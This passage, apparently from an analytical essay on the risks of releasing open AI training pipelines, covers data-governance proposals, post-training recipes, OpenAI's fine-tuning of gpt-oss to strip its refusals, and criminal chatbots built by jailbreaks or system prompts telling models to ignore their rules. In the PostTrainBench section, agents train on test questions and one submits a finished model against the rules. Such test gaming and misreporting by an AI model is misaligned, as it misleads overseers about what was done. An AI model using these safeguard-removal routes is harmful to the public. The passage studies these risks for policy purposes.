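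The researchers considered their main finding a possible hazard because it shows that developers' safeguards can be removed cheaply. They published the paper but withheld the model weights, the filtered or removed data, and the fine-tuning code. They said that the paper and its appendix contain all the information needed to reproduce the results, and that all their data came from public sources. Withholding the rest does little to stop a competent group, as with the documents that O'Brien and colleagues withheld. But it means other safety researchers would have to pay for 23 training runs of their own to check the results in full.

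### The proposal to control new data

If filtered weights are easy to restore and the code is easy to write, data is the remaining place to intervene. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposed intervening there. The paper has twelve authors, though some news reports attributed it to more than 100 researchers. That larger group had endorsed a general appeal after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

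Newsmax quotes the paper as recommending limits on "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", with most biological data remaining open. The proposal follows the example of medical privacy, where governments already let researchers work with personal records under conditions. Co-author Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) explains that she is concerned about models trained on genetic sequences rather than ordinary chatbots.

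*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by some of the same researchers and others, describes how this might work. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of who uses the data |
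| 2 | Risky traits of virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Only for people with a verified identity |
| 3 | Risky traits of virus families likely to infect humans | Only for approved uses |
| 4 | What makes variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Only after screening, with the strictest security |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data, and staff or software would check the results before release. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for large AI training runs. If a model was trained on highly hazardous data, the operators would also keep its raw weights inside the environment. Neither the data nor the model would then become public, unlike in a full pipeline release.

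Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would have to review the classification by a fixed deadline. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as government grantees. They would not apply to a pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak, because sharing data quickly then saves lives.

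*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a January 2026 report from NTI, a nonprofit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, proposes setting conditions on access to the biological AI tools themselves. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) recommends replacing US agencies' incompatible data agreements with one tiered system, partly to make federal data more useful. Controls on tools can limit future models, but they come too late for weights that people have already downloaded, as do controls on data for sequences that are already public.

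### Whether data controls would work

The AISI study provides some of the first direct evidence on data controls. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model became worse mainly at those families, and its skill at the remaining families did not carry over to them. Maiwald and colleagues call this encouraging, because someone seeking to misuse a model who could not obtain data on one family would gain little by training on related families.

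Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, who are among the study's lead and senior authors, also helped write the data-level proposal, so they have an interest in the answer. That is no reason to doubt the measurements, but replication by a group with no stake in the policy would be valuable.

The study also found evidence that some skill transfers from non-viral to viral proteins. The team trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, which controls on pathogen data would not cover. This closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model in ranking viral mutations, and 33% of the gap on a second set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so viral data still gave an advantage.

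The obvious objection is that most of the relevant data is already public, as Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge. Their attack cost under $80 because the data it needed was public. Bloomfield and colleagues propose to govern only newly created data, so their rules would not have made this attack more expensive. New sequences from families that public databases already cover well would probably add little to what a model can learn from existing ones.

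The proposal looks stronger for laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, which are expensive and require specialists to produce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, says that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Where public data is scarce, a control on new data covers a larger share of the total, and a single large release can change what models are able to learn.

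But this part of the proposal assumes that a model needs such measurements to predict a virus's more dangerous traits. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several existing models predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, and that the framework would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences. The AISI study did not test this assumption. Maiwald and colleagues removed sequences from the training data, so their results provide no direct evidence about the value of withholding measurements. An experiment that added or removed measurements in the same way would better test the upper levels, although the researchers would need to run it under restrictions.

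Enforcement would also be difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the rules can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar ones, because data posted in one country is available in the others. But according to the notes for *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast episode with Pannu and Doni Bloomfield, most data in the upper levels originates in the United States. If so, American rules alone could cover much of it for a time.

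When a developer decides what to publish with a biological model, the origin of the training data matters more than the size of the model. Releasing a corpus drawn from public databases adds little risk because a misuser can already get the same sequences, and releasing the code adds little where others have published equivalents. Releasing the developer's own unpublished measurements of dangerous traits adds more risk, because anyone who downloads them can use them to fine-tune any suitable model, including better ones that come out later, whereas the weights hold only what one model learned. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling such data well would reduce concern about releasing models openly. Keeping a small part of the data closed could then make it easier to publish the weights, the code and the rest of the corpus.

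## Post-training recipes applied to other developers' weights

A post-training recipe can improve another developer's weights. Someone can download the strongest weights available, even if their developer has published nothing else, and post-train them with the data, code and settings that another developer released with a weaker model. The pretraining part of the pipeline is of little use here because the downloaded weights are already pretrained.

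Stronger open models make it pointless to retrain Olmo 3 for a harmful purpose, since better weights are free, but they make a post-training recipe more valuable, because it can be applied to those better weights. A developer who publishes a modest model with its full pipeline therefore can't assume that the pipeline is as harmless as the model. Fine-tuning downloaded weights is also the cheapest route to most harmful models, so a recipe that made it even cheaper would lower *C′* directly.

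### Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 405B

The best-documented example is a harmless one from Ai2. Meta had released Llama 3.1 in sizes up to 405 billion parameters, both as base models and as Instruct versions that it had post-trained. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 post-trained the same base models with its own recipe, which it published in full. The recipe used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the same stages Ai2 later used for Olmo 3. Ai2 collected prompts for each skill from public datasets, added synthetic ones to fill the gaps, and removed any that overlapped with test questions. The fine-tuning stage used about a million sample answers, mostly synthetic and drawn from models such as GPT-4o, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For preference training, Ai2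 compared the model's own answers with those of other models.

Ai2 worked the recipe out on the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and then applied it to the largest, which needed 256 GPUs running in parallel. In the reinforcement learning stage, 16 of them wrote answers and the other 240 updated the weights. Each round took about 550 seconds of writing, 25 seconds of copying the new weights across and 1,500 seconds of training. Ai2 stopped after 75 rounds for lack of computing time. If the three phases ran one after another, the stage took:

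75 × 2,075 seconds × 256 GPUs ≈ 11,000 GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, the price used above for Olmo 3, that comes to about $22,000. This excludes the two earlier training stages and the restarts caused by hardware failures.

Experiments at this size were expensive, so Ai2 did little tuning. It lowered the learning rate and kept most of the recipe unchanged. It also dropped two of the three sets of reinforcement learning problems, one because the model already solved nearly all of its problems and the other because it did not help much.

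| Tests | Meta's Instruct version | Ai2, after fine-tuning | Ai2, after preference training | Ai2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, rated by a language model (AlpacaEval 2) | 38.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Average of eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions | 83.1 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.6 |
| Safety | 86.8 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of all ten | 79.0 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

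Ai2's version beats Meta's by 1.7 points overall, but about three-quarters of that comes from the chat test. On the eight tests of ability, the lead is half a point, so Ai2 seems to have matched Meta's post-training rather than beaten it. Fine-tuning alone brought the model within about a point of Meta's on those eight tests, so most of the ability was presumably already in the base weights.

Ai2 also set some tests aside while it developed the recipe. Its two smaller models score 34.2 and 47.2 on these, behind Meta's at 36.4 and 51.3. The comparison may be unfair to Ai2, since nobody outside Meta knows whether Meta used the same tests during development. The exception is the science test GPQA, where Ai2's models lead by about seven points at the smaller size and four at the larger. Both developers started from the same base weights, so post-training seems to affect how much of its scientific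 knowledge a model can use.

The recipe doesn't help a misuser who would be content with Meta's finished model, which is free, but it could help someone who wants different behaviour from the same weights. In one of Ai2's experiments, leaving the safety examples out of the fine-tuning data lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on other tests by less than half a point. Someone who reuses the recipe can therefore leave out its safeguards with almost no loss in other performance. However, the safeguards in Meta's finished model could already be removed cheaply.

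Reuse by other developers tests Ai2's published recipe better than Ai2's own use does, because Ai2 knew the recipe better than any reader could. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports successful applications of the recipe to Hugging Face's SmolLM models and to Ai2's own OLMo 2. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) reports that the developers of Moxin, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained their own base model on Ai2's fine-tuning and preference datasets. They followed the settings Ai2 had published for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

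### The price once the experiments are done

Ai2's records for Olmo 3 show why a recipe saves proportionally more in post-training than in pretraining. Across both model sizes and all variants, Ai2 used about 138,000 H100-hours for the final post-training runs and about 1.64 million for the experiments behind them. That is about 12 hours of experiments for every hour of final training, compared with about two in pretraining. At $2 per H100-hour, the experiments cost about $3.3 million and the final runs about $276,000.

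At each size, the Instruct and Think models share one round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning before their training diverges. Morrison and colleagues list what each model's training required after that point.

| Model | H100-hours after the shared stages | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 4,169 | $8,000 |
| 7B Think | 10,046 | $20,000 |
| 32B Instruct | 7,128 | $14,000 |
| 32B Think | 96,561 | $193,000 |

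The shared fine-tuning adds about 18,000 hours at the larger size. Someone who started with another developer's 32-billion-parameter base model and followed the Instruct recipe would therefore need about 25,000 hours, which would cost about $50,000.

The Think model costs so much more because of the long answers it has to write during reinforcement learning. They averaged over 10,000 tokens and ran to as many as 32,768, and writing them used 87% of the energy in this stage. The GPUs that updated the weights spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers, even after a good deal of engineering to reduce the waste. Ai2 estimates that one technique, which starts a new answer as soon as a shorter one finishes, avoided wasting 54% of the work. Reinforcement learning improved on the results of preference training by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and 5 to 6 points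 on complex reasoning.

The compute objection is much weaker at these prices. A group with $50,000 cannot pretrain a 32-billion-parameter model, but it can post-train one, and a lack of skill or suitable data is more likely to stop it than a lack of compute. It would still need to run some experiments, since settings that suit one base model may not suit another. Ai2 only lightly tuned the settings for the 405-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the search for good settings can be short when the new base model belongs to the same family.

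### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If expert post-training adds a lot to open weights, then publishing the experts' methods could be dangerous. OpenAI ran the most direct test of whether it does before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

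"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" considers a misuser who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure budget for GPUs, but who cannot train a comparable model from scratch. The experiments imitated such a person using the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

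They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability stayed about the same. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, on public, in-house and synthetic data. They trained another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a test system to find hidden text.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, High means that a model can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing.

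Against other open models the results were mixed:

- On tacit laboratory knowledge, it was about level with Kimi K2.
- On finding errors in laboratory protocols, it was slightly ahead of R1-0528.
- On long written answers about biological threats, it was within the margin of error of R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.
- On a new troubleshooting test, it was clearly ahead of all three, but so was gpt-oss before the extra training.

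It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols.

The cybersecurity training achieved less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and several ways of sampling more answers, and none added more than four percentage points.

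OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even when fine-tuned with the company's "field-leading training stack".

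This is a rough upper limit on what know-how could add to these particular weights. OpenAI's own specialists gained almost nothing in cybersecurity, so another developer's published recipe probably wouldn't have added much either. The failures they saw were mostly general, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on such things. In biology, most of the improvement came from ending refusals, which takes no special recipe, and from training with the browser. Browser training takes more skill, but outsiders may have managed something like it. Wallace and colleagues included Perplexity's Deep Research product in their tests because the company had implied that it was DeepSeek's R1 adapted for web search.

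The study can't show what a public recipe adds, because OpenAI tested only its own private methods. An experiment that could show this would give three groups the same weights, domain data and computing time. The first group would have only ordinary fine-tuning tools, the second would also have a published recipe, and the third would have a leading company's private methods. The difference between the first two groups' results would measure what publication adds.

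The study also didn't test whether expert methods transfer to other developers' weights. Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no extra training and say they therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst. A rival with stronger pretraining and weaker post-training might have gained more from it than gpt-oss did. The specialist datasets were small, and the researchers did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, though they think doing so might have helped.

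They have one piece of contrary evidence on that last point. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They take this as a hint that further pretraining on biology would bring no quick gains. The comparison is little evidence about the effect of training on the documents that OpenAI removed altogether.

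OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, and it published only an outline of its methods, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The ceiling is also dated, because much stronger open weights have come out since August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could still bring open models to High capability.

### How scarce the skill is

This evidence may show that public recipes narrow the gap between experts and everyone else. In November 2024, according to Lambert and colleagues, post-training data had not been released for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Open recipes at the time lagged behind unpublished ones in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Tülu 3 then let anyone with enough GPUs come close to Meta's results. The paper also describes methods that Ai2 tried and abandoned,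 which helps readers avoid some dead ends. The leading companies still have unpublished techniques, so future recipes could presumably reveal more.

Alternatively, the skill may already be so common that another recipe adds little. People routinely publish "uncensored" versions of open models, and Wallace and colleagues cite several. Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest stage and has the most public examples, and by itself it closed most of the gap between the base Llama 3.1 405B and Meta's post-trained version.

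I think the second reading is closer to the truth today, partly because the first was true in 2024. Tülu 3, released that year, is still public, so a new recipe adds risk only where it improves on Tülu 3. Olmo 3's recipe improves on it mainly in training a model to reason at length, but as of late 2026 it is one of several public recipes that do this.

A recipe for general post-training also lacks the problems in the chosen field and the automatic way to check answers that a misuser would most need. Reinforcement learning of this kind requires both. Mathematics and hacking challenges have them, and a program can check a hacking challenge just by looking for the hidden text. Laboratory biology mostly has neither, because the real check is an experiment. Published recipes should therefore transfer more easily to cybersecurity than to biology, although OpenAI's attempt shows that a checkable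 task does not guarantee much improvement. A pipeline that included problems and automatic checks for a hazardous field would deserve more concern than one that contained only training code and school mathematics.

### AI agents that post-train models

An AI agent that could post-train a model unaided would make human skill matter less, with or without a recipe. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how close agents had come to doing this. Each agent got a base model with between 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, a test on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no starter code or training data. The four base models and seven tests made 28 combinations.

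| Model tested | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, asked directly | 7.5% |
| After training by an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| After training by an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Base models, shown a few examples first | 18.1% |
| After training by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

The best agent tripled the base models' score, but this was still less than half the official versions' score. Much of the gain probably came from formatting answers correctly. Base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format, which is why showing them a few examples more than doubles their score without further training.

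Agents did better on narrow targets. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% at calling software functions correctly, against 67% for Google's own version. This result calls for some caution because the same agent trained on the test questions in several other runs. A second language model checked every run for cheating and gave any run it flagged the untrained model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some cases. The agent also had only one test to improve on, while Google had to train its version for general use.

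Ten hours of GPU time cost at most $30. Fees for Opus 4.6 were $600 to $750, apparently for all 28 combinations, which would be roughly $25 each. A misuser who wanted one narrow skill in a small model, and had a way to measure it, could have had an agent attempt the training for less than $60.

These agents did have access to public recipes, since they could search the web, and they mostly trained on datasets that other people had published. Nearly all of them relied on supervised fine-tuning, and only those using Claude models tried reinforcement learning, usually in a small share of their runs. Rank and colleagues expect that matching the official versions will take reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models or new methods. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 document the first two in detail, so the agents fell short even though they could have found such recipes online. Ten hours on one GPU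 may be too little to follow them, given that official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours. Chen, Yang and colleagues have since built *Agent^2 RL-Bench* to test whether agents can design and run complete reinforcement learning pipelines, because supervised fine-tuning alone does well on existing benchmarks.

Cheating by agents would also be a practical problem for an unskilled user. The checks flagged agents 23 times for contaminating the training data with test material, and 12 of those flags came from 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the best performer. Someone who could not read the training code would see a high score and not know that the model had memorised the answers. After several failed attempts, an agent using Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted Alibaba's finished version of the model. This broke the rules, but using the finished version would be a sensible choice for a misuser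 in the same position.

The best score rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months, and more capable models have come out since these tests. Better agents could make a published recipe less useful if they can work out good settings without it, or more useful if they can follow its instructions and fix faults for people who could not have carried it out themselves. Running the same agent on the same budget with and without a recipe such as Tülu 3 would show which effect is larger, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

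## What people who misused open models actually used

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a language model that imitated an especially hateful online message board. He explained how he had built it from components other people had published, so outsiders know which ones he used. The evidence about chatbots sold to criminals is patchier because their sellers often lie about what they are built from.

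### GPT-4chan

Kilcher started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI had released in 2021. He fine-tuned it on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. Academic researchers had published these posts as a dataset in 2020. *Automated Trolling* reports that the dataset contains more than 134 million posts, and Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports that it covers 3.3 million threads.

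Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots on the same board. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. Users were puzzled at first but soon guessed from the volume that a bot was posting. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, along with code for running it on a server, but he did not release the code for the bots.

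In *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model's page, a user called KCramer asked the model's creator why he had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, added that no ethics board would have approved the experiment and that only registered researchers should get the model. Hugging Face's chief executive replied that the company disapproved of the experiment but had kept the model up because the model's documentation warned about its flaws. The company had only switched off the tool that let visitors try the model in a browser. After more complaints, Hugging Face rushed out a feature for restricting access and soon blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and put copies on other sites.

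AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports that hundreds of researchers and developers signed a public condemnation led by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University. Kilcher called the project a prank. He challenged Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm that would not be possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words".

The Gradient argued that GPT-4chan added risk because it produced hate speech without any further work, which would help someone who could program but knew little about AI. I think this is right, but it concerns the weights that Kilcher released. To judge the added risk of releasing a pipeline, we need to know which released parts he used to make the model.

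Kilcher needed GPT-J's weights and the forum posts he fine-tuned it on. GPT-J's training corpus, the Pile, was also public, but it played no direct part because whatever GPT-J had learned from it was already in the weights. The developers had also published their training code, with instructions for fine-tuning. This may have saved Kilcher some work, though general-purpose software could also fine-tune the model.

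GPT-4chan became hateful because it was trained on a research dataset of more than three years of 4chan posts, which was not part of any model's training pipeline. Collecting those posts himself would have taken the model's creator a long time, because 4chan deletes old threads. Restricting access to the dataset might have hindered him, but withholding the Pile, the base model's training data, would not have.

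A public corpus can still contribute indirectly by helping more developers train models whose weights misusers then download. That effect is hard to attribute to any one release. In this case, EleutherAI built the Pile itself and could have trained GPT-J on it without publishing the corpus.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

WormGPT went on sale in June 2023 on the hacker forum Hack Forums as a ChatGPT without restrictions. It cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year (Simonovich, 2025, *Cato CTRL Threat Research*). Its developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told the cybercrime blog Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid. He said that the service had used GPT-J since its launch and that its advantage was a large dataset. Otherwise, he said, it was no different from any uncensored model or a jailbroken ChatGPT, meaning one tricked into ignoring its rules. WormGPT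 closed in August, on the day the article appeared.

WormGPT and GPT-4chan thus started from the same model, whose corpus and training code were public. WormGPT's builder, like GPT-4chan's, seems to have needed only the weights and some data of his own. Two hundred customers paying €550 a year would bring in €110,000, roughly a twentieth of the cost of retraining the larger Olmo 3 model.

Other sellers then took over the WormGPT name. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two of these later versions and used jailbreaks to extract their system prompts, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a chatbot. One, launched in October 2024, appeared to run on Mistral's Mixtral, and its seller may have fine-tuned it. The other, from February 2025, passed customers' requests to Grok, a commercial model from xAI, with instructions to ignore Grok's rules.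 A language model's output is unreliable evidence of its origins, so these findings are weaker than they would be if he had inspected the software. But in the Mixtral case, the output included correct details of that model's design.

Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of another such service and found that it used Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. Ведомости's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) identifies the service as another WormGPT. According to CNews' *Positive Technologies и ИТМО* (2026), the model composed its answers from public articles on cybersecurity, and the system prompt instructed it to play an AI without limits. The advertised port scanning and polymorphic viruses did not exist. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

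Xanthorox, a more expensive service, cost $300 a month, according to TrendAI's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Its seller claimed to run it on his own servers without relying on any other company's AI, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, which the seller had connected using open-source software. Google's investigators concluded that attackers "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones instead.

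Researchers could not always identify the model. Хакер (2025), a Russian magazine, reports that Palo Alto Networks tested a service called WormGPT 4 but could not tell whether its makers had fine-tuned a model or jailbroken one. The makers disclosed neither its design nor its training data. The seller of Luciferus claims to have his own model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos could not confirm this and suspected, with low confidence, that the model was Alibaba's Qwen.

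| Case | Underlying model | What the builder added | Source of the identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | GPT-J (open weights, public corpus and code) | A public archive of forum posts | Kilcher's own account |
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J | A private dataset, according to the developer | Interview in Krebs on Security |
| WormGPT successor, October 2024 | Mixtral (open weights) | A system prompt, perhaps fine-tuning | The chatbot's output, extracted by Simonovich |
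| WormGPT successor, February 2025 | Grok (commercial service) | A system prompt | The same |
| WormGPT 4, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Xanthorox, reported February 2026 | Gemini and other commercial products | Open-source software connecting them | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Luciferus, reported September 2026 | Unknown, perhaps Qwen (open weights) | Unknown | A low-confidence guess by Sophos |
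| WormGPT service, reported December 2026 | Mistral 7B (open weights) | A system prompt and public articles | Leaked source code |

Three of the seven criminal chatbots used open weights, two used commercial services, and the models behind the other two remain unidentified. None of these accounts describes anyone using a model's pretraining corpus or recipe. The sellers who chose Mistral's models could not have done so, because Mistral has not published its training data.

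Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) also found that most criminal AI services did not appear to rely on original models. They were jailbreaks, fine-tuned open-weight models, or new interfaces to somebody else's product. Oleg Skulkin, head of threat intelligence at the Russian security company BI.ZONE, told Vedomosti that when a seller advertises his "own model", it is usually a modified open one. He said the buyers are mostly beginners who don't want to bypass a model's safeguards themselves or run one on their own hardware. Repeating a model's training is much more work than running it, so these buyers are unlikely to try.

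More skilled criminals run models themselves. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, while mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7%. Forum members rank models by how readily they comply, and some modify models themselves to remove the refusals. Many others can use models that somebody else has already modified this way. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under "abliterated", the usual label for such models.

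GLM and DeepSeek are among the strongest open-weight models, but their developers do not publish the training data. These users seem to choose models that are capable and comply with requests, and a public pipeline doesn't appear to attract them.

### Image models

The misuse of image models is more serious than anything in the table. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, reported in 2023 that offenders were making such imagery with openly available models, chiefly Stable Diffusion. Because offenders could run these models offline, no company could detect what they were doing. The charity has since reported that offenders also share adapted versions of the models.

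These offenders used released weights and added their own illegal material. Much of Stable Diffusion's original training data was also available, because its developers had used images from LAION-5B, a public dataset. But the charity described people adapting existing models, not training new ones. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that open image models carry a considerable marginal risk, and it suggests that nearly all of that risk comes from the weights.

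### No known case of retraining

No public report seems to describe a harmful model trained from scratch with a released pipeline. Some criminals have probably considered training their own models. Simonovich mentions signs in 2025 that they were recruiting AI experts to build custom models, and lists a tool, DarkBERT, reportedly trained on text from the dark web. But he does not say whether its makers started from existing weights, and eight months later Google's investigators still found attackers struggling to build models.

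How much this absence proves depends on the kind of misuser. For people who sell chatbots, it is fairly good evidence. A seller with a purpose-built criminal model would advertise it, as several sellers without one have done, and a security company that confirmed such a model would have a strong commercial reason to publicise it. Researchers have examined a number of these services and repeatedly found that they run on other people's models.

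The absence proves very little about governments or well-funded groups. They would have no reason to sell a model on a forum, and if they ran it on their own machines, no outsider would see the requests. Google could shut down the accounts behind Xanthorox because they were Google accounts. CBS News notes that Anthropic could detect and ban people whose use of Claude might support biological weapons development because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. Published reports therefore probably overstate the share of misuse that involves commercial services. They would be even more likely to miss a privately trained model, since analysts could not identify the models behind two services that were openly for sale.

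There has also been little time for such a case to appear. Olmo 3 is about a year old and K2 Horizon a few months old, so anyone misusing either pipeline for a long training run might not have finished, let alone been caught. GPT-J's corpus and code have been public since 2021, long enough for misuse to come to light, but stronger free weights soon removed any reason to retrain it.

Misusers have had cheaper options than retraining a model all along. One reseller in Bitsight's study offered GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, about a twentieth of the official price. Another seller's hacking tool ran on stolen access keys, so the keys' owners paid for the computing. At these prices, most misusers have had no reason to retrain a general-purpose model, even if they could easily afford to. This is the main reason the absence of retraining cases does not show whether the cost of computing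 stops them.

That could change if the developers of every strong open model filtered its training data well. People can still download models trained on unfiltered data, so their current behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do then.

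## LAION-5B and text corpora: hazardous content inside released data

Web corpora can contain illegal images, identity documents, working passwords and dual-use science, often without their compilers knowing. Anyone who downloads such a corpus can search it without training a model. The added risk depends on whether the material was already public and whether the corpus makes it easier to find. The harm also lasts longer if nobody can withdraw copied material.

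### The dataset behind Stable Diffusion

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, part of which was used to train the image model Stable Diffusion. LAION, a German nonprofit, published the dataset in 2022 with about 5.85 billion entries from Common Crawl, another nonprofit's free archive of web pages. Each entry contained a link to an image, its caption and a few other details, including a program's estimate of whether the image was pornographic. The images stayed on the websites that hosted them, so developers had to download them from the links before training a model.

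LAION-5B was too large for anyone to check by hand. Knowing Machines, a project that investigates training data, calculates that looking at each image for one second would take a person working full time 781 years. LAION relied on automatic filters and warned at launch that the collection was uncurated and that its links could lead to disturbing images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's leaders had known as early as 2021 that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) might get into its datasets.

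### How Stanford checked the links

In 2023 another researcher saw suspicious captions in a public dataset and tipped off the Stanford Internet Observatory, according to Fortune (2023). David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, could not simply open the links, because the law does not allow researchers to go looking for such images. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods that let his team check images without viewing them. He described the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

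1. The team took entries that LAION's own software had rated as probably pornographic and sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known abuse images.
2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may view such material, for confirmation.
3. It searched the dataset for entries that resembled the confirmed ones, and sent those links to PhotoDNA too.
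4. It ran images that PhotoDNA had not recognised through software from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, that tries to detect abuse images not yet on any list. The Canadian centre then checked the likeliest ones.
5. It compared the digital fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of LAION-5B, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media. The rest were unconfirmed but not necessarily harmless.

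Extrapolating these figures to the whole dataset would give far too high a number, because the team had started with the most suspicious entries. But the report called the confirmed count "a significant undercount". About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and some of those had presumably led to abuse images when developers downloaded the dataset. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true total was two to five times what his team had found.

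### The withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

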